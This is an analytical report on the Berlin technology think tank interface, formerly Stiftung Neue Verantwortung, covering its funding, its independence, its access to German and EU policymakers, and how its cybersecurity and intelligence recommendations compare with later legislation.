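# The influence of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now interface) on German and EU technology policy

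## The organisation, its funding and its independence

interface is a think tank in Berlin that writes analyses and proposals on technology policy for politicians and officials in Germany and the EU. Until 2024 its name was Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), roughly "Foundation for a New Responsibility". Its staff work on cybersecurity, online platforms, AI, semiconductors and state surveillance. They publish papers, comment on bills, brief ministries and testify in the Bundestag, the German parliament.

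### From fellowship scheme to technology think tank

SNV began in 2008, during the financial crisis, by bringing together young people from companies, public administration, universities and civil society to work on subjects such as smart power grids, urban industrial policy and European social policy. SNV lists among its founding bodies the Federation of German Industries, the engineering academy acatech, the union of Germany's academies of sciences, the national sports confederation and the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder. Companies such as Bosch and the energy supplier EnBW helped fund it. By SNV's own account, the scheme worked best on questions of technological change, and in 2015 its executive committee accepted a management proposal to focus the organisation entirely on them.

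The old name was a little misleading, because many German *Stiftungen* (foundations) have an endowment, whereas SNV was a registered association, a legal form that needs no capital. Its leaders chose the word *Stiftung* to stress that it did not work for profit. interface is still a registered association, so it has to raise its budget from outside every year. At the end of 2025 it had about €875,000 of its own funds, according to its annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*), which would cover a little over four months of spending.

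The organisation changed its name in 2024 after shifting its focus towards Europe. It argued that no single country can deal with the problems that technology raises, and foreigners found the German name hard to pronounce. The headquarters stayed in Berlin. The organisation's website lists five programmes: cybersecurity policy, platform regulation, AI governance, global chips dynamics, and digital rights and surveillance. An in-house team of technologists collects data for them. Anna Wohlfarth, the executive director, is the only member of the management board, according to interface's *Legal Notice*. Stefan Heumann, who used to serve on that board with her, now sits on the advisory board.

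### Where advice can enter a German law

Most federal laws start in a ministry. Officials write a ministry draft (*Referentenentwurf*) and send it to other ministries, the states and outside bodies for comment. The cabinet then adopts a revised version as the government's bill, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, gives a first opinion. In the Bundestag the bill has a first reading and goes to a committee, which can hold a public hearing. The parliamentary groups nominate expert witnesses (*Sachverständige*), who submit written statements and answer questions at the hearing. The committee recommends amendments, the full Bundestag votes, and the bill returns to the Bundesrat, which can block some laws and only delay others. Finally, the federal president signs the bill.

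An adviser can influence a bill before a draft exists, while the ministry is taking comments, or in committee. Earlier advice probably has more influence, because the ministry has committed itself to less, but it leaves the least evidence. Committee hearings are on the record, but by then the governing parties have often agreed on most of the bill.

On 27 February 2026, the Interior Ministry published a draft law to strengthen cybersecurity. On 17 March, interface sent nine pages of comments to that ministry, the Justice Ministry, the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag. These dates come from the think tank's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Bodies that seek to influence federal law declare their aims, funders and submissions in this public register. In its entry, interface also declares lobbying costs of under €40,000 a year.

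The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt them. If the law is a directive, each country must then pass its own law to implement it, which gives advisers a second chance to influence the rules in their own country.

### The problem of attribution

Showing that a paper changed anything is much harder than documenting that it was sent to a ministry. In *How German think tanks emerged and where they are heading*, an article for the Berlin research institute MERICS, the political scientist Martin Thunert calls attribution a major problem in measuring what think tanks achieve. He writes that one can only very rarely credit a policy to a single think tank's research or recommendations, because "policy input comes from many places."

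Thunert describes several routes to influence: research that slowly changes how officials and journalists see a problem, direct contact with government, and meetings between different groups. The first may well be the most important, but it leaves the least evidence.

Three kinds of evidence are available. Financial records show who funds the organisation and what the money is for. Records of hearings, appointments and meetings show access, which is necessary for influence but does not prove it. Recommendations can also be compared with later legislation to judge whether the state adopted them fully, partly or not at all, or has yet to decide. A match does not prove that the recommendation caused the law, because several groups may have asked for the same clause, a court or an EU directive may have required it, or a well-informed adviser may have recommended what a ministry already planned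 to do. Attribution needs further evidence, such as an official crediting the advice or a distinctive passage from a paper appearing in a bill.

In a spring 2026 newsletter, interface (2026) asked its readers to complete a survey on how its cybersecurity work shapes policy and "where it may fall short".

### The accounts

For 2024, interface's *Financial Transparency* reports an income of €1,856,207. Of this, 72% came from charitable foundations, 19% from public grants, 5% from fees, 1% from company donations and 3% from other sources. Salaries made up 78% of costs.

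The organisation had 27 funders. The largest on the itemised list was the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, which gave €606,000, of which €135,000 was for cybersecurity and the rest for general costs. Luminate, part of the philanthropic group of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, gave €350,000, and the federal commissioner for culture and the media gave €346,000. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, gave €305,000, and Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave €219,000.

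These figures are inconsistent. The itemised grants, donations and fees add up to about €2.73 million, some €870,000 more than the stated income. The cost categories add up to €2,311,899, but the same page also gives a total of €2,508,000. The higher figure looks like a mistake, because the annual accounts also show 2024 costs of €2,311,899. The accounts do not resolve the income discrepancy, since they give a third figure of about €2.33 million.

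Timing is the most likely explanation. Foundations often pay for several years at once, and at the end of 2024 interface held €1.23 million in donations that it might still have to repay. The stated income closely matches what the think tank declared to the Bundestag for the same year. The April 2026 version of Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists donations of between €1,370,001 and €1,380,000 and public grants of around €350,000. The amounts for individual funders, however, differ greatly.

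| Funder | Website, 2024 | Lobby register, 2024 | Lobby register, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | €606,000 | not named | not named |
| Luminate | €350,000 | not named | not named |
| Culture and media commissioner | €346,000 | €190,001–200,000 | not named |
| Stiftung Mercator | €305,000 | €580,001–590,000 | €890,001–900,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | €219,000 | not named | not named |
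| Foreign Office | €110,000 | €150,001–160,000 | €260,001–270,000 |
| Carl Zeiss Stiftung | €32,000 | €180,001–190,000 | €260,001–270,000 |

The register names a private donor only if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and a tenth of all donations. It does not name Hewlett for 2024, so by its count Hewlett gave less than about €138,000 that year. Hewlett is therefore the main funder according to the website, but Mercator is according to the register. Both may be right if one counts money when it arrives and the other counts money set aside for the year's work, but interface does not explain the difference beside the figures.

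In 2025 interface had an income of about €2.37 million and costs of about €2.36 million, which left a surplus of €7,771. Mercator supplied more than half of the declared donations. The Foreign Office was the only public body to give more than €10,000.

### The independence rules against the record

interface calls itself "uncompromisingly independent" and has three rules about companies. No company may give more than 5% of the budget. Company money does not pay for individual projects. And interface "generally" accepts nothing from companies that its work directly affects. That qualifier is missing from its description of itself elsewhere on the website, which rules such money out altogether.

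Two companies appear as donors on the 2024 list. Siemens gave €25,000 for core costs rather than a particular project. This was 1.3% of the stated income, well under the cap. The gift is hard to reconcile with the unqualified version of the third rule, because Siemens sells industrial control systems and software, and EU cybersecurity law applies to both. The version with "generally" leaves room for it.

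HiSolutions, a German security consultancy, gave €10,000 designated for cybersecurity policy. Such firms gain business when the law imposes new security duties. Under the present wording of the rule, interface could fairly argue that a programme is not a project. The older wording was stricter. In its accounts for 2021, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung stated that companies could not fund "a specific topic or project", but the same document listed €10,000 from HiSolutions for international cybersecurity policy and €83,014 from the antivirus company Avast for digital rights. Avast's gift was about 3% of the budget and so within the cap, but both gifts broke the rule on topics.

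The sums are small, though, and company money has shrunk over time. Around 2016 it made up 20% of a €1.2 million budget, from 14 donors that included Allianz, KPMG and IBM. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Financial Transparency (2019)* (2021), the share was 12% in 2019, when IBM, Lanxess and the appliance maker Bosch-Siemens Hausgeräte gave €50,000 each. It fell to 2% in 2020, rose to 10% in 2021 and was down to 1% by 2024, or nearer 2% if HiSolutions is included. These percentages leave out SNV's offices on Potsdamer Platz, which the owner let it use free of charge until September 2021. SNV put no value on the rooms in its accounts for 2019 to 2021, so nobody can check them against the 5% cap.

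Firms also pay fees, which the donation rules do not cover. In 2024 two consultancies, GOPA and Rhodium, paid a total of €86,000 for work on chips, more than twice what companies donated.

Public money raises a bigger question about independence than company money. The culture and media commissioner paid for research on how to audit online platforms' recommendation systems when the form of those audits was still largely undecided. The Housing Ministry paid €48,000 in fees for cybersecurity work. Foreign governments have also funded work in which they have an interest. The Korea Foundation, a South Korean public body that interface lists among its charitable foundations, gave €46,000 for work on chips, one of South Korea's main exports. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's accounts show that in 2020 the Dutch economics ministry and the Swedish and Finnish foreign ministries helped pay for its research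 on technology supply chains.

The Foreign Office is the clearest case of a funder that interface also advises. Its grants in 2025 paid for proposals on turning UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace into national policy, and for a study of Chinese cyber operations. On 6 March 2026 interface sent the Foreign Office, among others, a paper on how the EU should use the UN's new forum on cybersecurity, and entered it in the register as lobbying. Nothing suggests that the ministry dictated a conclusion, and such arrangements are common in Germany, where many institutes rely partly on public money. Still, a ministry's welcome for advice on a question it paid to have researched is weak evidence that the advice persuaded it.

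interface has a reply to all this. Its funders, it states, have no say over its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. It spreads its funding on purpose and publishes the amounts, funder by funder. SNV used to add that it thought of the topic first and then looked for someone to pay. The accounts give this some support: about 46% of the itemised money for 2024 came without restrictions, and a think tank that can spend nearly half its money as it likes is not easy to push around. But the other half came with a purpose attached. A funder who never touches a paper can still decide which programmes grow, simply by paying for some and not others.

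Some members of the advisory board have ties to the organisation's funders. They include Ben Scott of Luminate, Wolfgang Rohe of Stiftung Mercator and Christian Bär of the software firm DATEV, whose foundation gave €60,000 in 2024. Klaus Landefeld of eco, the internet industry's trade association, is also on the board.

A better test of interface's independence would be whether it criticises its funders. In the lobby register, it calls the German government's bill to implement NIS2, the 2022 EU directive on the cybersecurity duties of important companies and public bodies, a wasted chance to harmonise the rules. But that bill came from the Interior Ministry, which is not on the 2024 list of funders. Equally blunt criticism of funders such as the Foreign Office or the culture commissioner would be stronger evidence of independence.

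### Outside views

Outsiders have written very little about whether interface is independent. There seems to be no published assessment by LobbyControl, the German group that monitors lobbying, and no rating by Transparify, which awards think tanks up to five stars for disclosing their funders. A good rating would do little to settle the question because, according to Transparify's *What do we rate?*, the stars cover only what an organisation discloses about its income on its own website. interface discloses a great deal on its website, but some of the amounts do not add up.

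A more general criticism of think-tank funding applies to interface to some extent. The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for open lobbying, took up an investigation by the journalists of Follow the Money into American money in Brussels think tanks, and relayed experts' warning that financial dependence can turn into political influence. According to the website's figures for 2024, Hewlett, Luminate, Coefficient Giving and the Open Society Foundations, all built on American fortunes, supplied about 48% of interface's itemised funding. In 2020, Luminate and its sister organisation Omidyar Network alone accounted for nearly a third of SNV's budget. The register's figures for 2025 suggest dependence on one German foundation instead.

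Criticism in the Bundestag has come from the right and has concerned public money. Table.Briefings (2025) published an annex to the government's March 2025 answer to a question on the funding of non-profit groups. The annex covers bodies such as Greenpeace, the environmental association BUND and the energy think tank Agora Energiewende. In November 2025 members of the far-right AfD returned to the subject in *Förderung für soziale und zivilgesellschaftliche Organisationen in den Bundeshaushalten*, objecting that non-governmental organisations help to make laws and advise ministries while many of them receive substantial public funding (Rehm, Espendiller and colleagues, 2025). Neither inquiry appears to have singled out interface, though the AfD members' complaint describes its relations with the Foreign Office fairly accurately.

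## Access to parliament, ministries, the EU and the press

### Hearings in the Bundestag

Staff of SNV and interface have testified in the Bundestag since at least 2016, mostly on cybersecurity and intelligence. Sven Herpig, who leads the cybersecurity work, has appeared most often. Dashes in the table mark unknown details.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Subject | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
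| 26 September 2016 | Thorsten Wetzling | Interior | Intelligence services | – |
| 13 March 2019 | Jan-Peter Kleinhans | Foreign Affairs | 5G mobile networks | – |
| 8 April 2019 | Sven Herpig | Interior | IT security | – |
| 2 March 2020 | Julian Jaursch, Julia Schuetze | EU Affairs | – | – |
| 22 February 2021 | Thorsten Wetzling | Interior | Foreign intelligence law (BND Act) | – |
| 1 March 2021 | Sven Herpig | Interior | Second IT Security Act | – |
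| 25 January 2023 | Sven Herpig | Digital Affairs | Who is responsible for cybersecurity | SPD |
| 4 November 2024 | Sven Herpig | Interior | NIS2 bill | FDP |
| 13 October 2025 | Sven Herpig | Interior | NIS2 bill, second attempt | – |

Wetzling leads the work on surveillance. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokoll der 89. Sitzung* (2016) lists him as a witness alongside a former president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. In 2021 most of his fellow witnesses were law professors, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2021). Kleinhans worked on mobile networks before he turned to chips. In 2019 he took part in an expert discussion, which is less formal than a hearing, on how far foreign states could influence the suppliers of German networks. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Geladene Sachverständige* lists the other guests, including Deutsche Telekom,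 the Federation of German Industries and the vice-president of the BSI, the national cybersecurity authority. In March 2020 two of the six witnesses on the Deutscher Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2020) were from SNV.

At the Interior Committee's hearings in 2019 and 2021, each witness spoke for only five minutes, and each parliamentary group could ask two questions in the first round. The witnesses' written statements go into more detail, and the committee publishes them with the minutes.

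The subject of a hearing also limits what a witness can change. In April 2019 the committee was discussing three opposition motions rather than a government bill, and the governing majority usually rejects such motions. Herpig used part of the five minutes to complain that civil society's chance to comment on a bill depended heavily on someone leaking the draft, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2019).

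Two years later, little had improved. Manuel Atug of AG KRITIS, a group of specialists in critical infrastructure, told the committee that the ministry had allowed 26 hours for comments on more than 100 pages of the second IT Security Act. Until then, he said, outsiders had known the drafts only from leaks. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 124. Sitzung* (2021) includes two unsolicited SNV papers, the first from May 2020, ten months before the hearing.

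Written comments do not always lead to an invitation. *Public comment on the German government's bill* (Jaursch 2024), by SNV's platform specialist, came nine days before the public hearing on the German bill to implement the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. The table leaves this comment out because it shows only an attempt to reach the committee.

### What a nomination shows

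Parliamentary groups tend to nominate witnesses whose evidence they expect to help their case. The liberal FDP chose Herpig as its only witness at the November 2024 hearing, and the centre-left SPD had nominated him in January 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Liste der Sachverständigen*, 2023). Both parties were in government at the time, so these invitations matter more than one from an opposition group that cannot amend a bill on its own.

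A nomination does not make the witness an ally of the party, though, or commit the party to the witness's advice. At the 2024 hearing the Greens nominated Claudia Plattner, who heads the BSI, a federal agency, and speaks for no party. The conservative CDU/CSU nominated Timo Kob of HiSolutions, the consultancy that donated to interface that year, and Andreas Könen, who had represented the Interior Ministry at the 2021 hearing and was by then a think-tank fellow. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2024) lists all three.

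Herpig is clearly not one party's expert. There is no recorded nomination by the CDU/CSU, which has run the Interior Ministry for most of the years since 2016, but this may mean little because the lists up to 2021 do not give the nominating groups. There are also signs of contact with conservatives in Berlin's state parliament, where a committee heard Herpig in November 2025 at the request of the CDU and the SPD, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/60* (2025). Herpig had spoken to the same committee about cyberattacks in December 2023, under an agenda item from the Greens (Herpig (2023), in *Mündliche Stellungnahme*).

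### Seats on commissions and councils

A seat on a commission gives an adviser far more time than a hearing does. The Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI brought together 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. The parliamentary groups picked the experts, and *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (Bartol and Röspel, 2018) presents the SPD's choices. Stefan Heumann, then on SNV's management board, was one of the outside experts, according to the EconBiz library record *Stefan Heumann*. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists Heumann under the Greens as a deputy member of a project group.

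The commission worked for two years and presented a report of some 800 pages on 28 October 2020, as Röspel (2020) announced in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*. Heumann therefore contributed to an official document, but his influence on it is hard to trace because the text is so long and he was one of 38 members, chosen by a group that was then in opposition.

In 2019, Heumann also joined the steering group for Germany's roadmap on AI standards. Andreas Steier's *Expertengremium Normung Künstliche Intelligenz* lists a Labour Ministry official and a manager from the German subsidiary of IBM, then an SNV donor, in the same group.

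The National Cyber Security Council is closer to government. It is supposed to set the strategic direction of German cybersecurity policy, and interface now says it is a member. In April 2019 Herpig asked the Interior Committee what the council did. On 15 June 2021 Herpig addressed the council itself as an invited speaker on the government's draft cybersecurity strategy. In *Mündliche Stellungnahme von Dr. Sven Herpig*, Herpig (2021) told its members that the council needed fundamental reform, and that abolishing it was also an option if the government did not want it to lead. Herpig also called the draft strategy unacceptable to civil society and asked the government to leave its adoption to the next government.

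SNV could criticise the Interior Ministry directly and still get a seat. It is less clear how much the ministry listened. In the speech, Herpig credited one state secretary with involving civil society more. But according to a written addendum, the serious dialogue on surveillance and IT security that the government had promised for years still did not exist.

SNV's staff also met politicians in less formal groups. HIIG's *Sounding Board* (2022) lists Jaursch on the 2022 sounding board of a research project on platforms and democracy, alongside officials from the Foreign Office and the labour, justice and digital ministries, two members of the Bundestag and the Green MEP Alexandra Geese. One of the Bundestag members was Manuel Höferlin of the FDP, who had put forward one of the motions at Herpig's 2019 hearing and was among the members in charge of the IT security bill in 2021. The Wirtschaftsrat's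 *BAG Cybersicherheit Portrait 2022* (2022) names Höferlin as a contact of the cybersecurity working group of a business association close to the CDU, and also names Herpig, alongside managers from Cisco and Deutsche Bank. Few people work on German cybersecurity policy, and an adviser who has been in the field for years can probably reach a member of parliament without a hearing.

### The lobby register

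The most detailed record of interface's contact with the federal government is its own entry in the Lobbyregister (version of 29 June 2026). It lists nine legislative aims and eight papers. All eight papers went to members of the Bundestag, and six also went to ministries or the Chancellery.

| Sent | Subject | Recipients in government |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act | none |
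| 8 October 2025 | German NIS2 bill | none |
| 25 February 2026 | Digital skills for green jobs | Labour, Digital |
| 6 March 2026 | The EU and the UN's cybersecurity forum | Foreign Office, Chancellery, Interior |
| 17 March 2026 | Active cyber defence | Justice, Interior |
| 9 April 2026 | AI summaries in search engines | Digital |
| 5 May 2026 | Large AI computing clusters | Chancellery, Digital, Research, Environment, Economy |
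| 28 May 2026 | Personal data that intelligence services buy | Chancellery, Interior |

In active cyber defence, the state intervenes in computer systems or data traffic to stop or trace an attack. The ninth aim, a new intelligence law with clear limits on automated data analysis, has no paper attached.

The last paper in the table, which is 97 pages long, went to the Chancellery and the Interior Ministry 19 days before interface published a study on the same subject. Officials therefore probably had the findings before the public did.

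No ministry appears as a recipient before February 2026, but contact may have begun earlier. SNV commented on the draft BND Act in *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung* (Wetzling and Vieth, 2020) during the government's official consultation, almost three months before Wetzling testified on the same reform. *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Beteiligung von Spitzenverbänden, Fachkreisen und Verbänden* (Herpig), written for a similar Interior Ministry consultation in 2026, cites Herpig's earlier papers of 2020, 2022 and 2023 in its footnotes, which suggests a long campaign on one question.

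For 2025, interface declares lobbying costs of €30,001 to €40,000 and 0.30 of a full-time post. It names five people who lobby: Wetzling, Herpig, Christina Rupp, Julia Hess and Lena-Maria Böswald. The declared staff time equals about a day and a half a week for all five combined, and the costs are less than 2% of the year's budget.

In its own Lobbyregister entry for the same year, the monitoring group LobbyControl declares €410,001 to €420,000 and 2.82 posts, more than ten times the money and about nine times the staff that interface declares. This does not show that LobbyControl has ten times the access or lobbies ten times as much, because each organisation estimates its own figure and they describe their lobbying differently. LobbyControl includes open letters, public protests and petitions. The activities interface describes are answering questions from politicians and officials, attending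 hearings and expert meetings, and approaching officials to learn what they need. The months of work behind a 97-page study presumably count as research, even though the study reaches a ministry.

The register also omits contacts with officials below the rank of head of unit, who are often important because they write the ministry drafts. LobbyControl wants these contacts included, and it wants the government to publish senior figures' appointments with lobbyists, as the European Commission does. For now, outsiders can see which papers interface sent to a ministry but not whom its staff met there.

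interface also gains contact through paid work, such as the cybersecurity work the Housing Ministry paid for in 2024. It declares that it does not lobby for any client.

### Staff moves

The only government work the register entry records is Herpig's placement (*Hospitanz*) in the Interior Ministry or one of the bodies under it, which ended in March 2025. This could mean the minister's own offices or an agency such as the BSI, and the entry does not give the length of the stay or the duties. Such a placement lets an adviser see how officials work and gives the officials a contact they know. It did not noticeably soften Herpig's stance, since interface sent members of parliament its criticism of the ministry's NIS2 bill that October.

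Julian Jaursch has left interface and now works on enforcing the DSA at German and EU level, according to his speaker biography for re:publica 2025, a digital conference in Berlin. The biography does not name his employer. If he works for a regulator, he now helps to supervise platforms after spending years arguing about how Germany should do so. Comparing papers with laws would not show this kind of influence.

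### Access in Brussels

interface's access to the EU institutions is less well documented. interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications* includes two responses to Commission consultations on the DSA, one about the rules for auditing platforms and the other about the public database of platforms' moderation decisions. Anyone may answer such a consultation, so a response shows effort more than access. Evidence of closer contact, such as testimony to the European Parliament or a seat on a Commission expert group, is lacking, and so is a figure for lobbying costs in Brussels to set beside the German one.

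Some of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's access to EU policymaking runs through German politicians and diplomats. The 75-page paper on the EU Cybersecurity Act went to members of the Bundestag, who do not vote on EU laws but can press the German government, which does. The programme for the think tank's *Europe's 5G challenge*, a lunch discussion with Kleinhans as a speaker, opened with a welcome from the cyber attaché at Germany's mission to the EU. Such diplomats take part in negotiations between governments, but a welcome speech is little evidence of what they do there.

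Kleinhans has also testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The biography on the commission's website, *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), traces his interest in chips to his work on the trustworthiness of 5G suppliers.

### The press

Journalists quote interface's staff on subjects well beyond German law. On 21 July 2026 interface listed a *New York Times* article on France's move to restrict social media for children, which featured its researcher Jessica Galissaire. Two months earlier interface had published a tracker of such age limits across the EU, which gives reporters a ready comparison of national laws. On 16 June 2026 it published a study on spy agencies that buy bulk data and listed a press report on the same subject.

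Wetzling appeared in a *Financial Times* feature on the German government's plans to give the BND more powers. According to interface, he argued that German law restricts the service less than is commonly assumed in public debate.

A quotation shows that a journalist considered the person knowledgeable and could reach them. It may also help to change how readers, including some officials, see a problem, which is the slow kind of influence that Thunert describes. It doesn't show that a minister read the article or acted on it. The examples also come from interface's own website, and interface has an incentive to list coverage in the *New York Times* but not articles that quoted someone else.

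### Outside assessments

No independent public evaluation of interface's influence seems to exist. None of its large funders (Hewlett, Luminate, Mercator and Coefficient Giving) appears to have published one, and no academic study or think-tank ranking seems to have measured its effect on legislation. The strongest claims come from speaker biographies. *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a biography written for the electronics trade fair productronica, states that his work "informed the EU Chips Act as well as several European governments". It gives no examples, so "informed" could mean that officials copied a proposal or that one of them read a paper.

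Official documents mention SNV, but most of these mentions show only that a paper was received. The minutes of the March 2021 hearing, for example, reprint SNV's two unsolicited papers together with 18 other submissions, including those of a health insurers' association and the public broadcasters.

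## Cybersecurity and intelligence recommendations compared with the laws

SNV and interface have testified on cybersecurity and intelligence more often than on any other subject, so any influence on legislation should be easiest to find here. The table compares their main recommendations with what the state later did. The labels describe how closely the two match, whatever the cause.

| Recommendation | Made in | What followed | Label |
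|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding which software flaws the state discloses | 2018 | A promise in the 2021 coalition agreement | Not adopted |
| No new criminal law in the IT Security Act 2.0 | 2019 | The ministry dropped it from later drafts | Adopted |
| An evaluation of that Act | 2020 | The bill of January 2021 required one | Adopted |
| No orders to clean up customers' devices | 2021 | The Act of 2021 introduced them | Not adopted |
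| A separate law on 5G suppliers | 2021 | The rules stayed in the Act | Not adopted |
| A more independent BSI | 2019 | One sentence in the Act of 2021 | Partly adopted |
| A clearer division of duties between agencies | 2019 | Overlapping new powers in 2026 | Not adopted |
| Harmonised NIS2 rules | 2025 | The German law of November 2025 | Not adopted |
| Changes to the EU Cybersecurity Act | 2025 | A Commission proposal | Undecided |
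| As little intrusive cyber defence as possible | 2026 | The law of November 2026 | Not adopted |
| Stronger and more unified control of the BND | 2016 | The BND law of 2021 | Partly adopted |
| Advice on data that intelligence services buy | 2026 | No law yet | Undecided |

### Vulnerability management

Most software contains flaws that its manufacturer has not found. A police force or intelligence service that learns of one can either tell the manufacturer, who fixes it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it, for example to break into a suspect's phone. Secrecy is risky because criminals and foreign services may find the same flaw.

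Herpig developed a procedure for this choice with a group of international experts. SNV published it in August 2018 and presented it to the Interior Ministry, as Herpig (2019) told the Interior Committee. Under this procedure, any agency that learns of a flaw has to submit it. The state then decides whether to disclose or withhold the flaw through an interagency process governed by law. According to Herpig (2023), the duty to submit also covers flaws in products that an agency has bought or received from a foreign partner. Without that clause, an agency could avoid the procedure by buying its hacking tools instead of writing them.

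Herpig argued that the model would work only if the government adopted all of it. If the government did not, Herpig wanted the law to require every federal agency to report each flaw immediately through the BSI so that the manufacturer could fix it. Herpig preferred the original model because it could handle cases such as a flaw in malware, where reporting the flaw to the maker would help criminals.

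SNV repeatedly brought the proposal back to parliament. In March 2021, Herpig (2021) pointed out that the BSI has to help other federal agencies with their work, but those agencies don't have to pass on the flaws they find or buy. Herpig wanted the government to introduce the procedure that year. The ministry had already been planning its own for years, so even if the government had introduced one, it would have been hard to credit SNV alone.

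In their coalition agreement of late 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP promised to introduce "effective vulnerability management, with the aim of closing security gaps". SNV shared this aim, but its procedure would have let the state keep some flaws secret. The agreement went further than Herpig had, promising that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open.

The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without keeping the promise. In a statement to the Bundestag that month, Herpig cited the 2018 proposal again. The DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, also asked for clarity on how the state handles vulnerabilities. In March 2026 Herpig wrote that Germany still had no transparent procedure for deciding whether to disclose or withhold a flaw, and there has been no sign of one since.

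SNV failed here even though it had a detailed model, an early meeting with the ministry, several hearings and a written promise from the governing parties. The obstacle was probably inside the ministry. It supervises the BSI, which wants security flaws closed, but also the federal police forces, which would have to give some of them up.

### The IT Security Act 2.0 and 5G suppliers

The second IT Security Act of 2021 gave the BSI new powers over networks and providers. It may now, for example, set up decoy systems to attract attackers and order telecoms providers to clean up infected devices. The ministry produced three drafts before the government's bill of January 2021, and SNV commented during this process, so comparing the versions shows what changed after each comment.

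According to Herpig, several changes followed SNV's advice. The first draft, from March 2019, would have tightened criminal law. SNV objected that May, and the ministry removed those passages. The ministry later dropped a confusing category of infrastructure and limited the purposes for which the BSI may examine IT products, as SNV had suggested in June 2020.

Of SNV's recommendations, the one on evaluation best matches the legislation in timing. On 3 December 2020, two days after the date of the third draft, Herpig and Kleinhans (2020) complained in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf „IT-Sicherheitsgesetz 2.0“* that the draft contained no separate evaluation. The bill of 25 January 2021 included one. SNV may have had some effect here, but it was not the only critic. The Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that scrutinises federal bills, had accused the ministry of breaking the principles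 of good lawmaking in several ways. The ministry also had a precedent, because the first IT Security Act had required a partial evaluation. In addition, the list of successes comes from SNV itself.

SNV had less success on the larger points. Herpig asked the Bundestag to delete the clean-up orders, arguing that they interfere with people's own computers and add no obvious protection, but the orders became law.

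Kleinhans wrote the section on 5G suppliers. The debate about them was largely over whether to trust the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Under the bill, a network operator had to give the Interior Ministry a declaration in which a component's manufacturer vouched for its whole supply chain. The ministry then had a month to allow or forbid the component. SNV agreed that several ministries should assess suppliers together and take security policy into account. But it thought this political judgement did not belong in the law that governs the BSI, a technical agency. It also doubted that certifying individual components would work in 5G networks, which run increasingly on software that manufacturers can change quickly.

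SNV wanted the rules on banning critical components moved to a separate law, but the Bundestag kept them in the Act. It changed them again in November 2025 as part of the NIS2 law, according to Euro Security's *Cybersecurity* (2025). Bitkom, the digital industry's association, also disliked the rules, but for different reasons. It wanted the BSI and the network regulator to define these components by technical criteria.

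The same statement contains some evidence of independence. Herpig told the committee that exempting the Foreign Office from the BSI's new powers was hard to understand and possibly dangerous. The Foreign Office later became one of interface's larger public funders.

### The BSI's independence and the division of duties

The BSI belongs to the Interior Ministry, which can give it instructions. SNV worried that companies and other ministries would not fully trust a security agency whose superiors also promote state hacking. In 2019 Herpig asked the government to examine looser arrangements, such as those for the data protection commissioner or the Federal Statistical Office.

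The 2021 Act added one sentence, under which the BSI bases its work for the ministries on scientific and technical findings. In March 2021 Herpig had complained that the bill did not deal with the BSI's independence at all, so the sentence was probably added after the hearing. If so, it was one of the few visible changes made when most of a bill is already fixed. Herpig called the new sentence timid. The 2021 coalition agreement promised to make the BSI more independent.

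Herpig then proposed six steps in January 2023, including that the ministry stop telling the BSI what conclusions to reach and that members of the Bundestag be able to inspect a register of the ministry's instructions to the BSI. The BSI still belongs to the ministry. The CDU/CSU and the SPD had already promised to strengthen the BSI as an "independent and neutral" source of advice in their 2018 coalition agreement, a year before Herpig's testimony, so the demand did not originate with SNV.

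SNV's advice on dividing cybersecurity duties among agencies has had even less success. It published a map of the bodies responsible for cybersecurity, and by 2023 it had counted more than 80 at federal level. Herpig wanted an independent commission to review them and warned that the government might otherwise just give new powers to a system that did not work. In March 2026 Herpig made much the same complaint about the draft law on cyber defence, which gave powers to several agencies at once without rules for how they should coordinate or settle disputes.

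The police union GdP (2026) agreed, expecting confusion over whether the Federal Police, the BKA (the Federal Criminal Police Office) or a state force was responsible for a given attack. The industry association Bitkom also asked for clear responsibilities in its comments on the ministry draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). Since neither group got what it wanted, the think tank probably did not fail because it was unpersuasive.

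### NIS2 and the EU Cybersecurity Act

Germany passed its NIS2 law in November 2025, more than a year after the EU's deadline. The law covers about 29,000 companies. In its Lobbyregister entry, *NIS-2-Umsetzungs- und Cybersicherheitsstärkungsgesetz* (2025), interface complains that Germany wasted the chance to harmonise its rules and remains as fragmented as before. The DIHK wanted the law to follow the directive strictly, because companies that work in several countries would otherwise face different definitions. In *Bundestag hearing on the proposed NIS2 legislation* (2025), the telecoms association VATM warned of duplicate federal and state structures.

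The law moved towards SNV's position on one smaller point. In 2021 Herpig advised against creating a purely German category of "companies in the special public interest" before the EU had set its own rules, but the Bundestag created it anyway. The NIS2 law replaced it with the directive's categories, though Germany had to implement the directive regardless of SNV's position.

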